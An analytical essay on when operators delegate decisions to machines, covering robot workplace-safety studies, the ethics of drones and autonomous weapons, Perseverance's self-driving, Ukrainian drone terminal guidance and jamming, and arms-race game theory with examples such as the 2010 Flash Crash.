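*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the best evidence on injuries. It covers reprogrammable machines that do jobs such as welding, painting and carrying materials without a person at the controls. Most follow fixed programs, so they are more automated than autonomous, but they do take over dangerous work.

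The researchers had yearly injury records for American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, but they didn't know which workplaces had robots. They therefore estimated how exposed each local labour market was:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's share of local jobs in 1990) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

In a made-up example, if a fifth of an area's jobs in 1990 were in carmaking and the car industry added 10 robots per 1,000 workers, the area's exposure rose by 2. The researchers then tested whether injury rates fell more in areas where exposure rose more.

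American firms might have bought robots for reasons that also affected injuries, such as a rise in orders. To reduce this problem, Gihleb and colleagues predicted exposure to robots in America from the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries. A rise in an American firm's orders shouldn't affect how many robots European factories buy. The researchers also found no sign that the areas that later gained robots had already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001.

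An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers is estimated to reduce injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16 percent, and by 28 percent in manufacturing. The actual increase over the period was much smaller, about 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which corresponds to 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. These are rates per worker, so the decline isn't simply a result of robots replacing some of the staff.

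Injuries serious enough to keep people away from work didn't fall significantly. The margin of error makes a reduction of more than about 6 percent unlikely, although Gihleb and colleagues note that employers may report these injuries unreliably. The robots seem to have mainly prevented injuries that led to treatment, lighter duties or a transfer to another job.

In the same areas, the same increase in robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5 percent and the number of days on which people said their mental health was poor by 14.9 percent. Suicides didn't change significantly. Gihleb and colleagues attribute these harms to pressure on jobs and the fear of losing them. Their results for Germany fit this explanation. Robots there didn't cause disruptive job losses, and the researchers found a 5 percent reduction in disability and no significant effect on mental health. If they are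 right, American employers made work safer for those who kept their jobs, but some of the harm fell on people outside the factory.

A study of Chinese cities used a similar measure of exposure and found larger benefits. *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 0.254 fewer serious accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. It attributes most of this effect to existing jobs becoming safer and less than 2 percent to people who stopped working. Factories that start with more dangerous work have more injuries to prevent, which may be why deaths fell in China while serious injuries in America didn't.

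Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40 percent fewer severe injuries and 77 percent more non-severe injuries in American warehouses with robots, the reverse of the pattern Gihleb and colleagues found. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones, while the others included sprains and repetitive strain, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). The robots took over heavy lifting and long walks. The remaining work was more repetitive and much faster, and some workers had to pick two to three times as many items as those in ordinary warehouses.

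With these percentages, total injuries rise unless severe injuries were originally about twice as common as the rest. But a broken leg and a sore wrist count equally in that total, and many people would accept several sore wrists to prevent one broken leg. The employer may not have to make that choice, because Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace, which managers can change without giving up the robots.

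Robots can also kill people their sensors are meant to protect. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes an accident in which a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water bottling company. The forklift had sensors designed to detect workers in its path and stop the vehicle.

### The principle of unnecessary risk

In *Moral Predators* (2010), a defence of remotely piloted military aircraft, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that removing people from danger is a moral duty. He bases this duty on what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*.

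1. A commander orders someone to do something that is justified.
2. A person who gives such an order shouldn't expose the other to a risk of death that does nothing to help achieve the goal.
3. A drone can do the task as well as an aircraft with a crew.
4. The drone's crew is in much less danger.
5. Using the drone doesn't violate justice or make the world worse in some other way.

The commander must therefore use the drone.

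The principle is hard to reject as a general rule about giving orders. If an army owns a Wheelbarrow robot that can deal with a bomb, an officer who sends a technician to do it by hand needs a good reason. The same applies to a mine manager who sends a driver into an unstable pit when a driverless truck could do the job.

The conclusion holds only if the other steps do. According to a 2016 essay in The Brooklyn Rail, the duty to protect soldiers seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. An army fighting an unjust war should stop the attack, and making the attack safer for its own side may only help it continue. The third step fails if the drone's camera shows less than a person on the spot would see. Most objections to drones concern the fifth step, since critics claim that the weapon makes the world worse even though it protects its crew.

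### Why autonomy needs a further premise

Strawser's argument directly supports remote operation. It gives much less support to autonomy, because a pilot in Nevada who hands the decision to software is hardly any safer. Anyone who uses the argument to defend autonomous weapons also has to argue that remote operation still exposes people to a risk that autonomy would remove.

Autonomy can sometimes remove people from danger that remote control would leave them in. In Ukraine, many pilots of small drones work within a few kilometres of the front, and the enemy hunts for them. A drone that needed no guidance after launch would let them leave sooner. A longer-range radio or a relay might do the same, and if either works as well, the pilots' safety is not a reason to prefer autonomy. Autonomy also keeps people out of danger where no link can reach the machine and the only alternative is to send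 a person.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen extends the principle from the risk of death to psychological risk and to moral risk, the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful killing. Olsthoorn notes that remote pilots, though safe from gunfire, may suffer from post-traumatic stress and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Riesen argues that if an autonomous weapon obeyed the laws of war as well as remotely operated weapons do on average, armies should use it to spare their pilots this harm.

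When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, Riesen expects designers, testers and regulators to share the blame that might otherwise fall on one young pilot. He thinks this is better even if the total blame stays the same, because a heavy burden on one person is worse than the same burden divided among many. For example, if the badness of blame grows with its square, one person with 10 units suffers a badness of 100, while ten people with one unit each suffer a total of 10. If badness grows only in proportion to blame, the total is 10 either way and dividing it gains nothing. Riesen supports his view by comparing blame with pain. The comparison is plausible for distress but less so for guilt itself, since a wrongful killing doesn't obviously become less serious when more people are responsible for it.

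Riesen also argues that sharing the blame can't make the weapon careless, since it has no feelings to influence. But a person still decides to launch it, and a commander who expects less blame may launch it more readily. His claim that there is no other feasible way to reduce the harm also needs evidence, because armies could first try shorter shifts and better psychological care.

Strawser himself doesn't extend his principle to autonomous weapons, because he considers the objections to them strong enough to override it. He and his co-authors have argued that a machine will always lack the moral judgement that decisions in war require. Riesen replies, much as Heller does, that people make these judgements in advance, and adds that only testing can show whether a machine applies them reliably. The case for autonomy then depends on test results that Riesen doesn't have, so he concludes only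 that governments should keep developing such weapons and shouldn't ban them now.

### Whether safer force becomes more frequent

Critics object that leaders will use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Riesen answers, much as Heller does, that other weapons have this effect too, and adds that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. Strawser's supporters can't raise the objection only against autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot is already out of danger. Autonomy could still make the problem worse by letting an army fly more aircraft than it has pilots.

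In experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke asked Americans about possible military operations and varied whether drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops would carry them out. People supported force more when drones would replace ground troops. The difference between drones and piloted aircraft was smaller, which suggests that much of the effect comes from keeping troops off the ground and would occur with piloted aircraft too. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of what a government would do.

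Once a crisis has begun, using drones instead of crewed aircraft may help limit escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through a crisis in which the other side shot down one of their aircraft. Teams that lost a drone chose milder responses than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. Players know that nobody will die, so their choices may not match those of a government under pressure. But the American response was also restrained in a real case in June 2019. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

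Drones may therefore make leaders more willing to begin an operation and less likely to escalate it. These effects could partly cancel out, but neither the surveys nor the games show which is larger. An enemy may also be more willing to shoot at an aircraft with nobody in it, so these incidents could become more common even if each is less dangerous.

For civilians, the result depends on what would have happened without the drones. Suppose that a drone strike kills *d* civilians on average and a strike by a crewed aircraft kills *c*. If a share *s* of the drone strikes replace strikes that crewed aircraft would otherwise have made, and the rest wouldn't have happened at all, the change in civilian deaths per drone strike is

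*d* − *s* × *c*

Drones reduce these deaths only if *s* is greater than *d*/*c*. If a drone strike kills half as many civilians as a crewed one, more than half of the drone strikes must replace crewed strikes. The formula counts only deaths from the strikes themselves, so a full comparison would also need to count the people protected by the additional strikes.

Olsthoorn notes that states can use drones where they would not consider sending crewed aircraft. His examples are targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen, countries with which the United States wasn't at war. The drone's accuracy compared with a bomber's is irrelevant if the alternative was no strike, but the drone may have saved many lives on both sides if the alternative was an invasion.

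### Risk passed to civilians

An army can also protect its soldiers by using tactics that are more dangerous for civilians. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer. Olsthoorn's example is the Kosovo war of 1999, in which about 500 civilians died but NATO had no deaths. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, where they would have been easier to shoot down.

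The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid killing civilians on purpose, and must accept greater danger to themselves, within limits, to do so. A pilot who stays at a safe height and merely hopes that no civilians die doesn't meet this standard.

Drones can remove the conflict between soldiers' safety and civilians' safety. They can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and give their operators a better view of who is on the ground. Olsthoorn argues that rejecting them because their crews take no risk could mean more danger for soldiers and civilians alike, "just to prove your valor". This is a good answer to anyone who values a soldier's risk for its own sake. If Walzer's concern is for civilians, a method that protects them better should satisfy him even if its crew takes no risk.

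A drone's abilities protect civilians only if commanders use them for that purpose. A camera that can watch a house for hours doesn't help the people inside if the commander attacks after five minutes. The enemy may also retaliate against easier targets when it can't reach the pilots. Olsthoorn cites a commander of the Pakistani Taliban who claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. He had an obvious interest in exaggerating, but if the claim is even partly true, the attacks shifted some of the danger to people who had no part in the decision to strike.

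Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, treat the fair distribution of risk as the central question about autonomous weapons. They argue that such weapons are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will meet this condition. On this view, a weapon that saved ten soldiers but killed one more civilian wouldn't be justified just because fewer people died. The army would also have to justify the added risk to civilians. The same reasoning applies at a mine. If removing truck drivers from danger makes the water cart driver's job riskier, the manager owes that driver an explanation.

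### Killing without mutual risk

The legal scholar Paul Kahn makes a deeper objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many had no choice about serving. Kahn argues that they may kill one another because each side threatens the other, so both act in a kind of self-defence. If one side can't be harmed, it loses that justification. It is then more like a police force than an army, and should use force only against people who are individually guilty or dangerous.

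Defenders of drones reply that killing to protect others is also permissible. A fighter who can't harm a pilot in Nevada may still be about to attack a village or a patrol. Kahn's argument is therefore weak when the target threatens somebody, and much stronger when he is far from any fighting and threatens nobody at the time.

Another reply is that the objection would also condemn many older weapons, because a sniper or an artillery crew may be in almost no danger from the person they kill. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser, who describes drones as an extension of a long history of moving soldiers farther from their enemies. Kahn's supporters can answer that the sniper's side still accepts some risk over the course of a war, while a country that fights only with drones might accept none. The objection then applies to wholly one-sided campaigns, not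 to drones used in an ordinary war.

The most basic reply is that mutual risk was never what justified killing in war. Some philosophers hold that people lose their right not to be attacked when they take part in an unjust threat. A bank robber doesn't regain that right just because the police officer is wearing armour. On this account, soldiers who defend a just cause may protect themselves as fully as they can, and accepting danger doesn't justify fighting for an unjust one. The disagreement between Kahn and Strawser depends largely on whether ordinary soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill.

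Many soldiers have felt something like Kahn's unease. The poet Robert Graves, who served in the First World War, decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. Olsthoorn also discusses the political scientist Yvonne Chiu, who thinks such soldiers mistake war for a contest with equal chances. Letting an easy target go may also prolong a war and increase suffering.

Kahn's objection applies equally to remote and autonomous weapons, because neither puts an operator in the line of fire. But it doesn't apply to the ship's gun that shoots down a missile, since the missile threatens the crew and has nobody on board.

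### When riskier tactics are a benefit

The Defense Science Board lists "the ability to adopt riskier tactics because a system is unmanned" among the ways such systems improve safety. Riskier tactics can improve safety if the machine bears the added risk and people get the benefit. The Board presents this ability as an advantage but doesn't measure how crews behave.

Riesen points out that soldiers often can't use nonlethal weapons without putting themselves in serious danger, but an army can send a robot close enough to try. Like Arkin, he expects robots to hold fire longer than soldiers would. He cites the engineer John Canning's proposal for machines that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. A civilian who carries a gun for protection would then lose the gun and survive. Riesen acknowledges that a remotely operated robot could do most of this too.

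The benefit disappears when the additional risk falls on other people.

| Riskier tactic | Who bears the added risk | When it is a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drone flies low to see who is in a building | The drone, and anyone it might crash into | When the operator uses the better view to spare civilians |
| A ground robot holds fire until it is sure | The robot, and any soldiers or civilians it is guarding | When nobody depends on it for protection |
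| A bomb-disposal robot tries a method that may set off the bomb | The robot, and anyone still nearby | When people have left the area |
| A drone flies close to a hostile border | People on both sides, if the flight starts a fight | When the information is worth that risk |

An operator can check this by asking whether the tactic would still be acceptable if replacing the machine cost nothing. If a police force would still refuse to risk setting off a bomb beside an occupied hospital, its reason is the danger to the patients, which sending a robot instead of a technician does not reduce.

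## When the operator cannot reach the machine

An operator who is moved out of danger usually has to control the machine by radio. The signal may take too long to arrive, or the link may not carry enough data. Hills or enemy jamming may cut it off, and the transmissions may reveal the operator's position. Each of these problems, unlike the danger itself, is a reason to let the machine make some decisions alone. How much it has to decide depends on where the link fails, for how long, and whether the operator could get a better one.

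### Driving on Mars

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. A driver on Earth who saw a rock in a rover's path would be looking at a picture at least 3 minutes old, and the order to stop would take just as long to reach the rover. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the top speed of NASA's Perseverance rover as 4.2 centimetres a second. At that speed, the rover would travel at least 15 metres between taking the picture and receiving the order, and about 110 metres at the longest delay.

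A rover under manual control therefore has to move a short way, stop and wait. Suppose it moved 30 metres at a time, which takes 12 minutes, and the signals took 20 minutes for the round trip. In four hours it could make seven moves and cover 210 metres, provided that the drivers chose each path instantly. In practice, they need a working shift to study the images and prepare the commands, and the rover generally has to stop to communicate. The drivers usually direct no more than the first 30 metres of a day's drive themselves. The delay rules out steering from Earth, but the time people need to plan probably limits the distance more.

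Perseverance's navigation software photographs the ground as the rover moves, maps the hazards and chooses a path around them. In spring 2022 the rover drove 5,063 metres in 31 Martian days, and the software planned 94.8 percent of its driving. No earlier NASA rover had covered more than 1,906 metres in 31 days. Perseverance averaged 211 metres per drive, close to the earlier rovers' one-day record of 219. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it drove 411.7 metres in one day in June 2025. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that it passed the Opportunity rover's distance record in October 2026, having driven 45.22 km in about five and a half years. Opportunity took almost 15 years to drive slightly less.

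The comparison exaggerates the effect of delegation, because the team cut back scientific work in spring 2022 and picked a route that suited the software. The earlier rovers faced the same delay and also had self-driving software, but they used it for less than 7 percent of their driving. The software could make them 4 to 10 times slower. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and can drive itself at nearly full speed. The delay had always been a reason to delegate, but self-driving also had to become fast enough to be useful.

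Maimone and colleagues report that over 90 percent of Perseverance's driving was autonomous. Their breakdown, up to December 2025, shows that the rover drove 75 percent of the distance in a mode that steers around hazards and 23 percent in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth. The 90 percent figure probably includes stretches where the software analysed the terrain but people had chosen the path. If so, people let the rover choose its path for about three quarters of the distance.

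The link also has too little bandwidth to send everything back afterwards. A 200-metre drive produces more than 250 megabytes of images, and the team usually retrieves about one image pair in five.

### Limits that travel with the rover

People still use satellite images to choose the route and set waypoints up to about 120 metres apart. They also mark keep-out zones, because the software detects only the shape of the ground and may treat soft sand as safe.

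On one drive in 2022, the route passed between two crater rims with keep-out zones on both sides. The rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it drives. After about 470 metres over three days, the software could no longer find a path that was sure to avoid both zones, so the rover stopped. The planners had expected this. The rover followed their decision to stay out of the craters even though nobody on Earth could have intervened in time, and it lost only some driving time. Since February 2026 the rover has also been able to locate itself by comparing its pictures with a stored satellite map, which should make such stops rarer.

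Signal delay doesn't justify every kind of delegation on the Perseverance mission. In December 2025, according to NASA, the rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres using waypoints from generative AI. People on Earth normally choose the waypoints before the drive, so delegating that choice saves labour but doesn't address the delay.

### How a drone loses its pilot

In Ukraine the pilot is much closer to the machine, but the enemy is trying to break the link between them. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera. Many of these drones carry explosives and fly into their targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes Russian jammers that protect an area of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment.

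A jammer close to the target has a large advantage because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 250 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's (10,000 ÷ 250, squared). Better antennas and rapid changes of frequency can reduce this advantage, but a pilot may still have good control for nearly the whole flight and lose it in the last few seconds.

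The drone can also lose contact without jamming. A pilot with an antenna 4 metres high loses contact with a drone 20 km away when it descends below about 8 metres, by the horizon formula used earlier for the warship's radar. Hills and buildings raise that height. The signal can lag by two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A target vehicle at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place it has already left.

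### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last stretch by itself. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and confirms it with a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target in the camera's picture while another flies the drone towards it. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the attack can continue after the link fails. DroneXL (2026) puts the last stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres.

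With this arrangement, the pilot chooses the target but often does not control the final approach. Some long-range drones do the reverse. The Ukrainian Lyutyi flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mainly controls the final approach. Such drones have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. In both cases, the operator needs to delegate only the part of the flight where the link is likely to fail.

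The best-known hit rates come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A unit would then need an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 5 to 10. These figures are estimates from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, some of which sell the technology, and nobody seems to have counted hits in a defined sample of launches.

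The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without terminal guidance. For these pilots, a 70 to 80 percent success rate with guidance is an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, less than the three to four times that CSIS reports overall. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a typical range of 20 to 50 percent for FPVs and warns that the data are fragmentary.

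The 70 to 80 percent figure also depends on what counts as an attempt. If 40 percent of drones are lost before the pilot can lock on, even perfect guidance can't produce more than 60 hits per 100 launches. The Reset's *Drone Wars* repeats an estimate that only around 30 percent of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences. If that applied to guided drones, the 70 to 80 percent could only be a share of those that got close.

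Tests and accounts from the front differ on how well terminal guidance works. In one unit's trial of a guidance module, the first 10 launches all hit, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. Even a drone with a true hit rate of 80 percent would do that about one time in nine. A soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly. Terminal guidance very probably helps where jamming is heavy, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

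Ukraine has still adopted AI guidance quickly. According to Breaking Defense (2025), only 0.5 percent of the drones Ukraine had been buying had it, and Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half to have it in 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely among FPVs in 2025 and among longer-range drones in 2026. These longer-range drones include the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 km. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

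Janes says the Hornet's system can detect targets as well as follow and attack them. This delegates more to the machine than having it finish an attack on a target a pilot has already confirmed. If the software proposes the target, the pilot's confirmation is the main check that it is the right one, and a jammed link could prevent that check.

### Keeping a person in control

An operator can also respond to jamming by improving the link. Some FPVs unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly, and the cable carries the video and the pilot's commands. A jammer can't interrupt it, so the pilot keeps control until impact. It also gives off no radio signal for the enemy to trace. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

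A fibre-optic drone's cable is heavy and creates drag. Robotics Press' *Fiber-Optic FPV Drones Defeat Electronic Warfare as Russia Deploys Jam-Proof Strike Systems* gives one Russian model a range of 10 to 15 km and a price of $800 to $1,500, three to five times that of an ordinary FPV. These rough figures imply that an ordinary FPV costs about $300. One Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS, so a fibre-optic drone costs about two to four times as much as a guided one. Within the cable's range, an army that cites jamming as its reason for autonomy is therefore partly choosing the cheaper drone. Jamming is a much stronger reason for autonomy in a Hornet flying 200 km, far beyond the cable's range.

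A relay, usually another drone carrying a radio, can pass the pilot's signal over hills and retransmit it closer to the drone being flown. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* reports that relays, cables and carrier drones have extended the range of FPVs to roughly 20 km. In the earlier example, a relay 1 km from the drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 1,600 times to 16 times. A relay drone gives the army a second aircraft to fly and perhaps lose, and CSIS notes that relays aren't always available or reliable.

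Some drones also have a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction while they cross a jammed area. If the link returns on the other side, the pilot can resume control. The pilot delegates very little this way, but cruise control doesn't help when the jammer is beside the target.

Relays and stronger transmitters do not help operators hide, because they give the enemy more signals to trace. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed that his drone units struck about 10,000 enemy drone positions in a single month, according to The Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi*. That figure may be too high, since it is his own side's count, but operators on both sides have good reason to avoid transmitting. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, hopes to build a drone that needs only a point on the map from its pilot, then takes off, finds and bombs its target, and returns in complete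 radio silence.

### What the machine should do when contact fails

When the link fails, the machine still has to do something and nobody can send it instructions, so the operator must choose its default behaviour in advance. The need for a default does not by itself justify having the machine carry on with the task.

| Default when contact fails | What the machine decides alone | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
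| Stop and wait | Almost nothing | Lost time, and somebody may have to fetch it |
| Return to base | The way home | A failed mission, and explosives coming back towards the crew |
| Hold course until the link returns | How to keep flying steadily | It may hit something or fly past the target |
| Break off and crash in a safe place | Where to come down | A lost drone, and the target survives |
| Finish an attack that a person has confirmed | The final approach | Nobody can call it off |
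| Search for a target and attack it | What or whom to attack | Nobody has checked the target |

Stopping is a good default for a rover, which can wait on Mars for days. It is less safe when people have to fetch the machine, as with the driverless mine trucks that lost their network, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight.

The choice is harder for an attack drone because the enemy can respond to it. If the drone always breaks off when it loses contact, a jammer protects everything near it, including a gun that is firing on people. If the drone always attacks, jamming cuts off the only person who could still have called off the strike when the target turned out to be civilian. An army can also jam its own drones, as Ukrainian forces frequently do.

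Keeping a person in control makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. The Institute for the Study of War points out that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, yet Russian FPVs have often hit people who were clearly civilians. A United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

### When the situation changes after launch

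Limits set before launch can keep the operator's decision in force when the operator can't reach the drone, as the keep-out zones do on Mars. A commander might allow a drone to attack only one confirmed vehicle, inside a boundary on the map, and within 30 seconds of the pilot's last look. If the drone loses track of the vehicle or the vehicle leaves the area, the attack ends.

The time limit matters because the pilot approved what was on the screen at that moment. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each minute that something changes that would have made the pilot hold back, such as civilians coming up to the vehicle. The chance that the approval is out of date after *t* minutes is then

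1 − 0.99^*t*

Suppose that each minute there is a 1 percent chance of a change that would make the commander call off the strike. (This figure is invented, and it would be lower for a bridge than for a truck.) A drone that locks on from 500 metres and flies at 100 km/h arrives 18 seconds later, when the chance that such a change has occurred is about 0.3 percent. After an hour's flight, it is about 45 percent. Over the last few hundred metres, terminal guidance resembles firing a shell, which nobody can recall either. Unlike a shell, a drone can follow a moving truck from an empty road into a village, so the commander needs a boundary on the map as well as a time limit.

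Limits work only if the machine can detect that it has reached them. A clock and a map are enough for limits of time and place, if the drone can determine its position. Limits on the kind of target are much harder to enforce. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian module can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. Recognising a minivan doesn't show whether it is carrying ammunition or a family. Software that only follows an object in a picture won't detect that a vehicle's driver has got out to surrender.

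Perseverance stops when its software can't find a path that is sure to obey the limits. A commander could give a drone the same rule, so that it breaks off whenever it can't confirm that the attack is still within its limits. The rule would have greater drawbacks in war than on Mars, because some targets would escape and the enemy would learn to create doubt with smoke or decoys. If the commander rejects the rule, the drone will sometimes attack when neither a person nor software has confirmed that the attack is still within the limits.

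## Competition, cost and blame as reasons to delegate

Operators sometimes delegate to a machine that does the task no better than a person would. They may fear that a rival has already delegated, want to spend less on staff, or hope that somebody else will take the blame when things go wrong. A trial comparing the machine with a person can't test these reasons, because they depend on how the rival responds, what the whole operation costs, or who is held responsible for the harm.

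### The argument from competition

A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues in an opinion piece that a side that keeps a person in the loop will lose to an enemy that lets its machines decide. Software can cut the time needed to observe and understand a situation almost to nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. The enemy's cycle, with no person in it, will be orders of magnitude faster. The contributor applies this argument only to certain decisions in certain environments, and says only that adversaries "may" remove the person.

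This argument is similar to the earlier one about the decision window, but here the length of the window depends on the rival's choices. Two governments can't change the distance to the horizon, but they could both keep people in the loop so that neither has to react at machine speed. Whether they would stick to this depends on what each would gain by breaking it.

### A game with two armies

Suppose that two armies, A and B, each choose between keeping a person in the loop and letting machines decide. If both keep a person, each scores 0. An army that delegates alone gains 10 from being faster, and the slower army loses 20, since losing a battle often hurts more than winning one helps. If both delegate, neither is faster. Any army that delegates also pays for additional accidents, such as attacks on its own troops or a clash that nobody intended. The table shows the results for three different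 accident costs. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Who delegates | Accidents cost 4 | Accidents cost 15 | Accidents cost 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither army | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A | A 6, B −20 | A −5, B −20 | A −15, B −20 |
| Both armies | A −4, B −4 | A −15, B −15 | A −25, B −25 |

If the loss from accidents is 4, A does better by delegating, whatever B does. A gets 6 instead of 0 if B keeps a person, and −4 instead of −20 if B delegates. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and each gets −4, when each would have got 0 if both had kept a person. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

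If accidents subtract 15 from the payoff of delegating, A gets −5 by delegating alone and 0 if neither army delegates. Each army does best by matching the other, so A should keep a person if B does and delegate if B delegates. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If accidents subtract 25, A should keep a person even if B delegates, because accidents would hurt A more than being slower would.

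The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the gain from being faster than the other side outweighs the added harm from accidents. People who say that a country must delegate because its enemies will do so usually assume that it does, and seldom estimate either the gain or the harm. The gain may be small, as in the earlier air strike, where the flight took far longer than the decision.

In an assurance game, both armies can still end up delegating if they distrust each other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B has secretly delegated. If accidents subtract 15 from the payoff of delegating, A's average payoff is −20*p* if it keeps a person and 10 × (1 − *p*) − 15 if it delegates. Keeping a person is better as long as *p* is below 50 percent. If accidents subtract only 11, the limit falls to 10 percent, so a mild suspicion is enough to make A delegate.

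Such suspicions are hard to remove because a remotely piloted aircraft and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), argues that uncertainty about what rivals can do may itself drive an arms race in autonomous weapons. He also worries that in a crisis, a government that expects to lose a war fought at machine speed may be tempted to strike first. But he sees a reason for restraint too, because commanders don't want weapons they can't rely on or control.

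The army also has to count all the harm from accidents. If accidents do 15 units of harm in total but 11 of those fall on civilians in another country, an army that ignores foreign civilians will count only 4 and behave as though it were in a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty or a court that made it liable for the other 11 would change its best choice without making the weapons any slower.

In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch answers the claim that "if we don't build it, they will". She points to the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other states created over the objections of some major powers, and says those powers eventually abide by such norms. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia,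 which never joined. They kept to the ban until they no longer felt fairly safe, as the assurance game would predict.

### When fast systems react to one another

The argument so far assumes that accidents do an army the same harm whether or not its rival delegates. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that accidents could be much worse when both sides delegate. Two machines can each follow their instructions correctly and together do something that neither side wanted. The armies can't test for this beforehand because neither will show the other its software. Scharre calls the worst case a "flash war", in which machines begin or escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them.

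In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, probably to be slightly cheaper. The other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by about 1.268, which is enough to raise a price from $100 to the peak of $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so the problem came from the combination of the two rules rather than from speed. Faster programs would have given the sellers less time to notice.

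The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 had a similar cause and took minutes. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. At 2:32 p.m., a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours.

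High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms don't want to hold much for long, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program sold more as volume rose, as if the market could absorb more. Suppose real buyers want 1,000 contracts, and fast traders pass contracts around until the recorded volume is 10,000. Instead of 90 contracts, a program selling 9 percent of the volume then sells 900, nearly everything the real buyers want.

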